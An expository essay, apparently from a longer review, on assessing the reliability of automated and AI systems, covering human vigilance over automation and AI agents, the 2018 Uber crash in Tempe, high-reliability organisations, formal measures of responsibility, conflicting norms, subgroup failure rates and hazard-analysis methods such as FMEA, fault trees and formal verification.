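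Drivers also adapt to the safeguards meant to keep them attentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. The drivers learned to respond faster to the car's attention reminders, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

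IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of Volvo's similar system, in which the chance that a driver seemed disengaged more than doubled within a month. Familiarity may not fully explain this, because in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two groups became less attentive over a four-week trial, but a third was highly distracted from the start.

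People who supervise software agents have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, wrote code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and made a mistake that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

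Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51 per cent in the next three. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Better programmers fixed more mistakes, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

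A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few to establish how quickly vigilance fades. The agent also made mistakes in four out of six tasks, so the experiment can't show what happens when failures are rare.

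*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments that did vary how rare the target was. Students judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. The rarer these cells were, the larger the share the students missed, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51 per cent of them. A majority vote among seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not. Flagging an image whenever any one student judged it cancerous would catch more of these cells but also produce more false alarms.

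Classifying images is different from watching a drone, and one in ten is far more frequent than one in 10,000. But a field experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests a remedy. On a platform where people label medical images, the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells from 20 to 50 per cent in the practice images, on which people received feedback, and kept it at 20 per cent in the ordinary images. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Staged failures might therefore keep a person monitoring a drone alert, provided that they continued while the drone was in service.

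### Whether people and machines fail independently

A person and a machine might catch each other's mistakes, like the two braking channels. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this calculation for people who work with AI. If a person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent, both are wrong in 6 per cent of cases (20 per cent of 30 per cent), so the pair would have a reliability of 94 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this requires their errors to be only weakly related, and that complacent users may lose some of the benefit.

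A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent.

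The simulated AI was wrong in 30 per cent of those 40 cases, and when the AI was right, the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, so these numbers are close to those in the hopeful calculation. But the AI and the inexperienced radiologists were both wrong in about 24 per cent of cases instead of 6 per cent, and the figure for the most experienced radiologists was about 16 per cent. The AI's mistakes acted as a common cause because they also misled the radiologists. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they can't settle Wood's comparison of people with and without the system.

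People sometimes trust machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automation that diagnoses problems, which finds that people depend more on such automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than they should. In an experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust also depended on how reliable the automation was at first and did not follow later changes. A drone monitor who trained on the original drone might therefore stay alert after the upgrade, while a recruit who starts after it might never become as alert. An assessor can't assume that monitors will relax as much as the invented monitor did.

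A better display does not necessarily make human checking more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

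### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

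| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
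| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the design did not allow hard braking to make it less severe.

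The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. Its design did not consider pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, so an engineer who checked the software only against its design might find no failure. That would be a poor assessment, because Uber could have foreseen the missing requirement. Its operators routinely met such pedestrians and practised for them in training.

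Counting the operator as part of the system reveals another weakness. The design relied on the operator to brake in emergencies that the software would not handle, so the system had only one channel for emergency braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking during autonomous driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

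The sociotechnical account adds reasons why the operator was likely to fail. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show and looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road, one lap before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

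Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given the operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

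The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, and listed the woman's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight as factors. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when automation fails rarely, as in the drone example. But one crash can't establish how much Uber's operators had relaxed, and streaming a television show was a deliberate choice as well as a lapse of attention.

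Uber's later changes allow a comparison of the two accounts. In a simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. A technical repair would therefore have been enough to prevent this crash, but engineers made it only once they knew what to repair. Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Those measures might help with hazards that the software does not yet cover. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, later used the investigation to develop a broader framework of sociotechnical risks.

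### Whether organisations can produce reliability

Even an organisation without Uber's failings may not be able to prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose problems spread too fast for people to stop them. In *Complex Systems Failure*, Berniker (2012) explains that such systems have more possible paths to failure than any organisation can comprehend. Many failures start in the safety equipment itself, as at Three Mile Island.

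Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where some organisations ran dangerous technology with remarkably few serious accidents. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews, for example, changed constantly, but they trained continually, checked one another's work and let junior sailors stop a landing if they saw a hazard.

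Karl Weick, who studied carriers with Roberts, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to describe what such organisations have in common. These organisations pay close attention to small failures and distrust success. They resist simple explanations, stay alert to front-line work, practise recovering from errors, and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. Berniker admires this work but thinks Weick and Sutcliffe confuse technical failure with human error and say too little about how to design an organisation that supports these habits. He reports that one oil company could not see how to fit them into its normal operations.

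The disagreement is partly about rates. Perrow can be right that some accidents are inevitable even if good organisations make them rare. Ten organisations that each ran for ten years without a disaster would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that disasters occur less often than about once every 33 years per organisation. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records. To show that the organisations' habits caused those records, someone would have to find out how often organisations with the same habits have accidents.

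Uber's experience supports both sides. Its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The car's brakes also had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. As Perrow would expect, a second safety system created new ways to fail, and Uber dealt with this by switching Volvo's system off. After the crash, however, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on when each system should take priority, which shows that the problem was solvable once the organisation gave it enough attention.

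Berniker proposes that organisations define failure as any change in a technical process that nobody understands. By that standard, software that repeatedly reclassifies an object within three seconds has failed, even if the car passes safely. The Uber fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a team that investigated such events might have discovered the lost tracking history before anyone died. Berniker accepts that the team would receive many false alarms. Its members would then spend most of their time on harmless events, and the cell-image experiments suggest this would make them more likely to miss the few harmful ones.

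## Reliability relative to social norms and responsibilities

Uber's operator in Tempe was responsible for emergency braking in two senses. It was the operator's job beforehand, and the operator had to answer for a death afterwards. Yazdanpanah and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction. Forward-looking responsibility concerns who is assigned each task and whether they can do it. They link it to reliability, because a system works only if capable people or machines take on every task. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who answers for an outcome, and they link it to legality. They want researchers to express both kinds of responsibility in a formal language that software, engineers and courts can use.

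### Before and after a failure

Responsibility before an event and responsibility after it can fall on different agents, meaning people or programs that can choose how to act. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two driverless cars meeting at a junction. Neither car can guarantee that both cross safely, because neither controls the other, but together they can if one waits. So only the pair has forward-looking responsibility for a safe crossing. If they crash, though, each car is individually responsible, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping.

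The same paper distinguishes four judgements that people often conflate. It uses "norm" to mean a rule that marks a situation as desirable or undesirable.

| Judgement | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The agent could have prevented the outcome | Either car could have stopped |
| Blameworthy | It also knew enough to prevent it | A car that could not judge the other's speed may escape blame |
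| Accountable | It had the task, was able to do it and did not | A delivery car misses a deadline it could have met |
| Sanctionable | It broke a norm that carries a penalty, although it could have complied | A car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided |

In the Austin case, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that no school bus was loading. The worker could have prevented the violation and so was responsible in the weakest sense. Blame would depend on what the worker could see. Waymo could also have prevented the violation, for instance by asking a second person.

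Answering for past failures can make a system more reliable, so backward-looking responsibility concerns more than legality. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews research on accountability in government, management and other fields, and finds that learning is one of accountability's main purposes. Someone gives an account of what happened, someone else questions it, and the outcome may be a new way of working instead of a penalty. Uber's changes after the Tempe crash fit this description.

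Cranefield and Oren note that accountability can also make people too cautious. They expect rational software agents to avoid this problem, but whether they do depends on how designers set the penalties. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want autonomous agents to weigh possible penalties when choosing actions, and expect this to make the agents more prudent. But a taxi with a heavy penalty for collisions and none for obstructing traffic might be too cautious and stop for every plastic bag.

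### Giving tasks to agents that are able and accountable

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose that a system should give each task to agents that can do it and will have to answer for it. Two of them had already helped develop a formal method, TasCore, which *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020) explains with a family picnic. If the parents ask Cathy to drive and she has no licence, they can't fairly blame her when nobody drives. They also can't fairly ask Bob to clean the picnic spot if his eyesight is too poor to tell clean from dirty.

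Ability in TasCore therefore includes knowledge, because an agent can do a task only if it has a plan that works in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. The method assigns each task to a minimal group with such a plan, meaning a group that would no longer have one if any member were removed. It also requires that completing all the tasks achieves the overall goal, in this case the family's picnic. Afterwards, agents are responsible for the tasks they were allocated. If Alex was assigned the cooking, Bob is not responsible for bad food, even if Bob can cook.

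This method shows clearly why the invented taxi blocked a fire engine. The taxi's task was to stop safely in front of an object it could not classify, and the operator's was to move it when called. Both did their tasks, yet the fire engine waited four minutes because nobody had the job of keeping the road open. The taxi could not do that job alone because it could not determine whether it was safe to drive on, and the operator could not do it while calls took four minutes to answer. The two could do it together if the company hired enough operators to answer within seconds, which turns the fire crew's complaint into a staffing requirement that an engineer can test.

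TasCore is harder to apply to equipment that sometimes fails. In its model, each combination of actions has exactly one result, so an agent either can ensure an outcome or can't. But no operator answers every call in time and no camera recognises every object, so the method, if applied strictly, could hardly allocate any task on a real street. An assessor would have to replace "can ensure" with something like "succeeds at least 999 times in 1,000", and would need the engineers' tests to identify which agents qualify.

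### The degree of responsibility

A minimal group also has no backup, which conflicts with another part of the proposal. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe three software agents, of which only A is responsible for updating a stored value. If A fails, nobody can correct the value. If two coordinated agents shared the job, they would waste some effort, but the system could survive the loss of either. Spreading responsibility therefore makes a system more resilient. A designer could reconcile this resilience with TasCore by writing the backup into the task, for example "update the value even if one agent fails".

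To measure how far a system has spread responsibility, Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest a number that Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined for causes in general. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent decisive. If the agent did not help to cause the outcome at all, the degree is 0.

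Suppose a candidate wins all 11 votes in an election. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each of the other six would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result was 6 to 5, each majority voter was decisive, so k is 0 and their degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

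Chockler and Halpern point out that a component's degree of responsibility can also describe how well a system tolerates faults. If three components all produce a result that any one of them could produce alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the result would still occur if any two failed. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure.

An agent's degree of responsibility for a success differs from its degree for a failure. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy throwing rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. If one rock is enough to break the bottle, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the breakage, but if it takes two rocks, each has a degree of 1. When an agent and its backup both fail, each likewise has a degree of 1 for the failure, because the task goes undone only if both fail.

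| Two agents | Degree of each for success, if both work | Degree of each for failure, if both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Either can do the task alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| The task needs both | 1 | 1/2 |

A designer who adds a backup therefore halves each agent's responsibility for success but leaves each fully responsible if the task is not done. This helps with accountability, because neither agent can be excused on the grounds that its effort would have made no difference.

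### Testing the measure against failure rates

If the degree of responsibility corresponded to reliability, systems with equal degrees of responsibility should fail about equally often. Suppose two agents can each do a task alone, and each fails once in 100 demands (occasions when someone needs the task done). Both fail together about once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, but about 11 times in 10,000 if they share 10 per cent of their failures.

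| Arrangement | Degree of each agent for success, if all work | Failures per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that fails once in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent that fails once in 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Two agents that each fail once in 100, independently | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two agents that each fail once in 100, with 10% of failures shared | 1/2 | 11 |
| Two agents that each fail every second time, independently | 1/2 | 2,500 |

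The three pairs have the same degrees but very different failure rates, and one excellent agent does as well as the best pair. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all", although it always lies between 0 and 1. The degrees have no fixed total, adding up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. Chockler and Halpern thought "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and it would suit this use. The number shows how many other agents must fail before this one becomes decisive, but not how likely they are to fail.

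A supporter could reply that the model left out the shared cause. If the two agents run on one power supply and the engineer adds it to the model, the supply has a degree of responsibility of 1 and shows up as a single point of failure, because cutting the power would stop both agents. The measure is useful here, but only for causes that somebody has listed. Chockler and Halpern show how sensitive the result is to such modelling choices. If a modeller treats ten of the 11 unanimous voters as one block, the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Unlike a diagram, records of past failures can include shared causes that no engineer thought of.

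Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use probability to calculate responsibility. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in snow. The first car would have a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it braked, and the second a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Mu and Najib divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Each car's share is how much its choice raised the chance of a crash, averaged over the possible orders of counting the choices.

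Had both cars braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. If we count the first car's choice not to brake before the second car's, it raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6. If we count it after, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. The average increase is 0.64. The second car's choice raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.2 or from 0.6 to 1, an average increase of 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to have worked.

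These degrees add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, which an engineer would call the failure probability of the two cars' braking. It isn't assigned to either agent. The same method applies to the backup pairs in the table whose members each fail once in 100. If both agents neglected the task, each would have a degree of almost exactly 0.5, whether or not they share failures. The unassigned part would be 0.0001 if their failures are independent and 0.0011 if they share some. This more refined measure can't replace the engineers' failure probability because it uses that probability as an input.

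### Too many responsible agents, or none

Adding agents can also make it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible if at some point it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when this is true of more than one agent. They prove that if two agents decide in turn, each knowing what the other has done, the only way to rule out diffusion is to let one of them decide alone. With more agents, ruling it out requires a process that always ends by giving one agent the whole decision, which they call an elected dictatorship.

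Responsibility can become diffused between a main agent and its backup. If neither acts, both are responsible, because either could have done the task. This need not cause confusion if each has a separate task, since the main agent is then responsible for not acting and the backup for not noticing that the main agent hadn't acted. Diffusion does the most harm when two agents share one vaguely worded task and each expects the other to do it.

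The opposite problem is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. After the president orders a launch, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If one refuses, the missiles do not launch. Neither officer could have guaranteed a launch, because the other might have refused, so by this definition nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. The paper proves that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a decision process avoids these responsibility gaps if and only if it always reaches a point where one person can decide the outcome alone.

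That verdict depends on a demanding definition. If one officer turned the key and the other did not, most people would say the second officer stopped the launch. The Chockler-Halpern measure also gives that officer a degree of responsibility of 1. The theorem therefore does not mean that every system with two necessary parts leaves failures unexplained.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the term "responsibility void" for cases where a group is clearly responsible but its members' shares are unclear. They adapt an old legal puzzle in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, another then empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The traveller would still have died if either enemy alone had held back, so both are cleared if we ask only whether each act made a difference. Teams of humans and robots raise similar problems. When surgeons and robots take turns controlling an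 operation that fails, a seemingly safe step by one may have made the other's failure unavoidable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest keeping a record of who controlled what and when.

Degrees of responsibility fill the void in the canteen case, but they depend on how the case is modelled. In a simple model, where the traveller dies if either enemy acts, each enemy has a degree of 1/2. In a more detailed model, the traveller dies of thirst without drinking the poison, and the poisoner's degree falls to 0 by the reasoning that Chockler and Halpern apply to a rock that arrives after the bottle has broken. They expect that a court would probably still hold the late thrower partly responsible. They also note that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the harm. For example, if Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full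 price from Suzy.

Degrees of responsibility also don't account for what agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A lawyer may argue that blame depends on what someone should have known. Uber, for instance, should have known that its cars would meet pedestrians away from crosswalks.

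### When norms conflict

Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold an agent liable for breaking a norm only if it had another option. This condition is hard to apply when the other option breaks a different norm. They imagine a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital for urgent medical care. The passenger may come to harm if the car keeps to the speed limit, but speeding breaks a safety rule. Conflicts can also involve privacy, as when a car keeps its route secret on its owner's instructions and so withholds information that another car needs to avoid a collision.

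One proposal is software that ranks norms by priority. It would rank individual norms instead of broad principles, because an agent may have to choose between a personal value, a task from its organisation and a public regulation even when all three fall under the same principle. The software would store several rankings drawn from different ethical theories, instead of seeking a single correct one, and work out responsibility under each.

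In a simple version of this, Waymo's November 2025 update in effect ranked staying stopped for a school bus above keeping out of the bus's way. But a ranking helps only if the car recognises which norms apply. The car in Austin would have driven on under either ranking, because it accepted the remote worker's mistaken "No".

Using several rankings means reporting several failure counts. Suppose a fleet of taxis makes 1,000 emergency trips to hospital, and 200 of the passengers would arrive too late if the taxis kept to the speed limit. The company considers three policies. Under the third, the taxi keeps to the limit and the company arranges for an ambulance to meet it on the way, which saves 150 of the 200.

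| Policy | Failures if the speed limit ranks first | Failures if the passenger ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep to the limit | 0 | 200 |
| Speed when the passenger would otherwise be late | 200 | 0 |
| Keep to the limit and call an ambulance | 0 | 50 |

The company can reject the first policy without settling the ethical question, because calling an ambulance is at least as good under both rankings. Choosing between the other two still requires deciding which norm matters more.

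### What researchers have built

Implementations and experiments since 2022 are hard to find. Naumov and Tao contribute theorems. Mu and Najib add methods for checking a model and for finding stable strategies when agents trade reward against responsibility, illustrated with the cars in the snow. Cranefield and Oren describe their work as a research agenda and do not offer complete solutions. Earlier work studies how people judge responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) based a model of these intuitive judgements on the Chockler-Halpern measure, and pointed out that causal responsibility does not automatically become blame or legal responsibility. Such a model may help predict whom the public will hold responsible for a crash, but it doesn't show how to prevent crashes.

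The claim that responsibility reasoning makes autonomous systems more reliable remains a plausible hypothesis until someone tests it directly. Its best support is the ordinary engineering evidence that backups work, which does not depend on the formal theory. A direct test would compare how often two similar groups of agents fail when only one group has responsibility reasoning. The experimenters would first have to choose a definition. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles about the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

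### Legality or trustworthiness under another name

A critic may say that reliability judged by social norms is already called legality when the norms are laws, and trustworthiness when they go beyond the law. Some researchers do define trustworthiness and reliability in overlapping ways. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) counts an AI system as trustworthy in a given use if it functions correctly there according to explicit requirements fixed in advance, which is close to the engineering definition of reliability.

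However, obeying the law is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A taxi that stops for every plastic bag may break no law, but its passengers can't rely on it, while a taxi that speeds to hospital breaks the law but does what its passenger relied on it to do. Even when the same norm is at issue, a court asks whether a particular car illegally passed a particular bus, while someone assessing reliability asks how often such cars do so.

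Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. Ramchurn and colleagues call a partnership between people and AI trustworthy if its members can rely on each other, combine their strengths and answer for their actions. An autonomous fleet that almost never fails would be reliable, but it would not be trustworthy by this definition if it belonged to a chain of companies so tangled that victims could not find out whom to sue.

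The objection still has some force. Once an assessor has chosen the norms and counted the violations, the result is an ordinary failure rate with a broader definition of failure. An engineer could fairly say that only the required function has expanded. Yazdanpanah and colleagues define no separate quantity that would show otherwise. Their proposal makes more sense as a view about what belongs in a specification and who should hold each task than as the discovery of a new property.

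### Whose norms count

The other objection is that the same taxi could be reliable by one group's norms and unreliable by another's. Researchers often don't specify whose norms they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. The most common label it gives to the papers' goals is "underspecified", and many of the papers did not clearly define the norms they relied on or who held them.

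Assessing reliability relative to a social norm is not a serious problem in itself. An engineering figure is also relative, to a stated function and stated conditions, and that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once an assessor states the norm, how often a taxi breaks it is a matter of fact. Dönmez and Falenska also report that social scientists generally find that cultures differ more in how they weight shared values than in which values they hold. Every city would count hitting a pedestrian as a failure, but cities might differ over whether a taxi should give way to someone who steps off the kerb mid-block.

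Choosing the norms is a harder problem, because the company has an interest in the choice. It could wait for its results and then adopt the norms that make them look best. Fixing the norms before the test would prevent this, and so would reporting results under several sets of norms, as in the hospital example. Letting the machine learn its norms from people's behavior is not neutral. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that a car trained on aggressive drivers will drive aggressively, and may encourage the people around it to do the same.

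### Groups with different failure rates

Even when everyone accepts the same norm, a system may meet it much more often for some people than for others. Suppose the norm requires a taxi to stop for anyone on a crossing, and the company has promised at most one failure in 1,000 encounters. The invented figures below cover 100,000 encounters before a software update and 100,000 after it.

| People on the crossing | Encounters | Failures before the update | Failures after the update |
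|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 98,000 | 49 (1 in 2,000) | 19 (1 in 5,158) |
| In a wheelchair | 2,000 | 20 (1 in 100) | 40 (1 in 50) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 69 (1 in 1,449) | 59 (1 in 1,695) |

The update doubled the failure rate for wheelchair users, which was already 20 times the rate for people on foot. Yet the company keeps its promise on average both before and after the update, and the update seems to make the taxis more reliable. A wheelchair user who encountered these taxis 200 times a year could expect two failures a year before the update and four after it. A person on foot with as many encounters could expect one failure about every ten years before the update and one about every 26 years after it.

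An engineer can report a separate figure for each group, just as for each type of user, but the statistics do not determine which groups to separate. Splitting encounters by coat colour might reveal a fault in the cameras, while splitting them by disability, age or skin colour is also relevant to fairness. A change like the one in the table may escape regulatory review. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that under the EU's AI Act, an update can shift a system's performance for a subgroup without triggering a new assessment.

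Reliability also takes longer to test for small groups. By the clean-record formula, the company needs about 3,000 failure-free encounters with wheelchair users to show that it keeps its promise to them. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of encounters, the company needs about 150,000 encounters in total. It could test faster by staging crossings on a test track, but it would have to know in advance which groups to include.

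## Methods of assessment under each notion

A company can stage a test only for a problem that someone has already thought of, such as a taxi failing to stop for a wheelchair user. Hazard analysis is the search for problems before they cause harm. In some methods, analysts start from a machine's parts and work out how each could fail. In others, they start from the harm, or from the people involved, and work out how things could go wrong even if every part works.

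DAISY, a prototype robot for triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care) in hospital emergency departments, is simple enough to analyse under both notions. According to the University of York's *DAISY*, patients go to a bay where the software guides them through measuring their blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen. They also enter details such as age and sex, and report their symptoms and the affected parts of the body. A program called dAvInci applies clinicians' rules to these data and suggests possible diagnoses, tests, simple treatments and referrals. The patient returns to the waiting room, and a clinician reads the printed report and accepts, changes or rejects the suggestions. The University of Toronto's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)* adds that the robot is not for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment.

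### Starting from the parts

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank the ways a system's parts could fail. For each part, they write down how it could fail, what would happen if it did, and how anyone would notice. Many then rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the ratings, and address the failures with the highest products first. Engineers repeat the analysis when the design changes.

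The failures and ratings below are illustrative and do not come from DAISY's developers.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen sensor | Reads too high | Report omits a dangerously low oxygen level | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Touchscreen | Patient types 36.5°C instead of 39.5°C | Report omits a fever | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
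| Rules | No rule covers a rare condition | Report does not suggest it | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Printer | Prints nothing | Clinician starts without a report | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements, although they are only ranks. A failure rated 9, 2 and 5 gets the same product as one rated 3, 6 and 5, even if the first could kill a patient and the second would only waste time. The list of failures also depends on how the system is described. In York's account, patients type in their own readings, but *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023) describes devices with a wireless connection. If the devices send the readings themselves, a lost connection replaces the typing error on the list.

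A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the event is that nobody notices that a DAISY patient is urgently ill. The sensor gives the program a misleading reading for one such patient in 500, and in a tenth of those cases the symptom questions also fail to reveal the problem. Both must happen, so the probabilities multiply to 1 in 5,000. A missing rule causes the program to miss the problem in another 1 in 2,000. Either route is enough, so the probabilities add up to about 7 in 10,000. If the clinician then notices the illness in nine in ten of these patients, 0.7 in 10,000 go unnoticed.

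The last step assumes that the clinician is equally alert whatever the report says. If a reassuring report has the same effect as the wrong suggestions had on radiologists, the clinician might notice only half of these patients, leaving 3.5 in 10,000 unnoticed. An engineer can add this dependence to the tree only if they think of it.

Engineers are trying to adapt these methods to AI. The British workplace safety regulator presented a proposal, which was not official policy, to combine FMEA and fault trees with two other established methods for AI in industry (HSE, 2025). The proposal listed dependence on training data and gradual changes in operating conditions among the extra sources of failure.

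### Checking a design against its specification

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a model of a system meets its requirements in every situation the model allows. Engineers supply the model and write the requirements in a logical language. Software then returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks a requirement.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALMI, a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, if the user agrees. In a hypothetical design, engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. Software that checks the design finds a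 sequence testers might never have tried, in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal and the robot calls for help only after five minutes.

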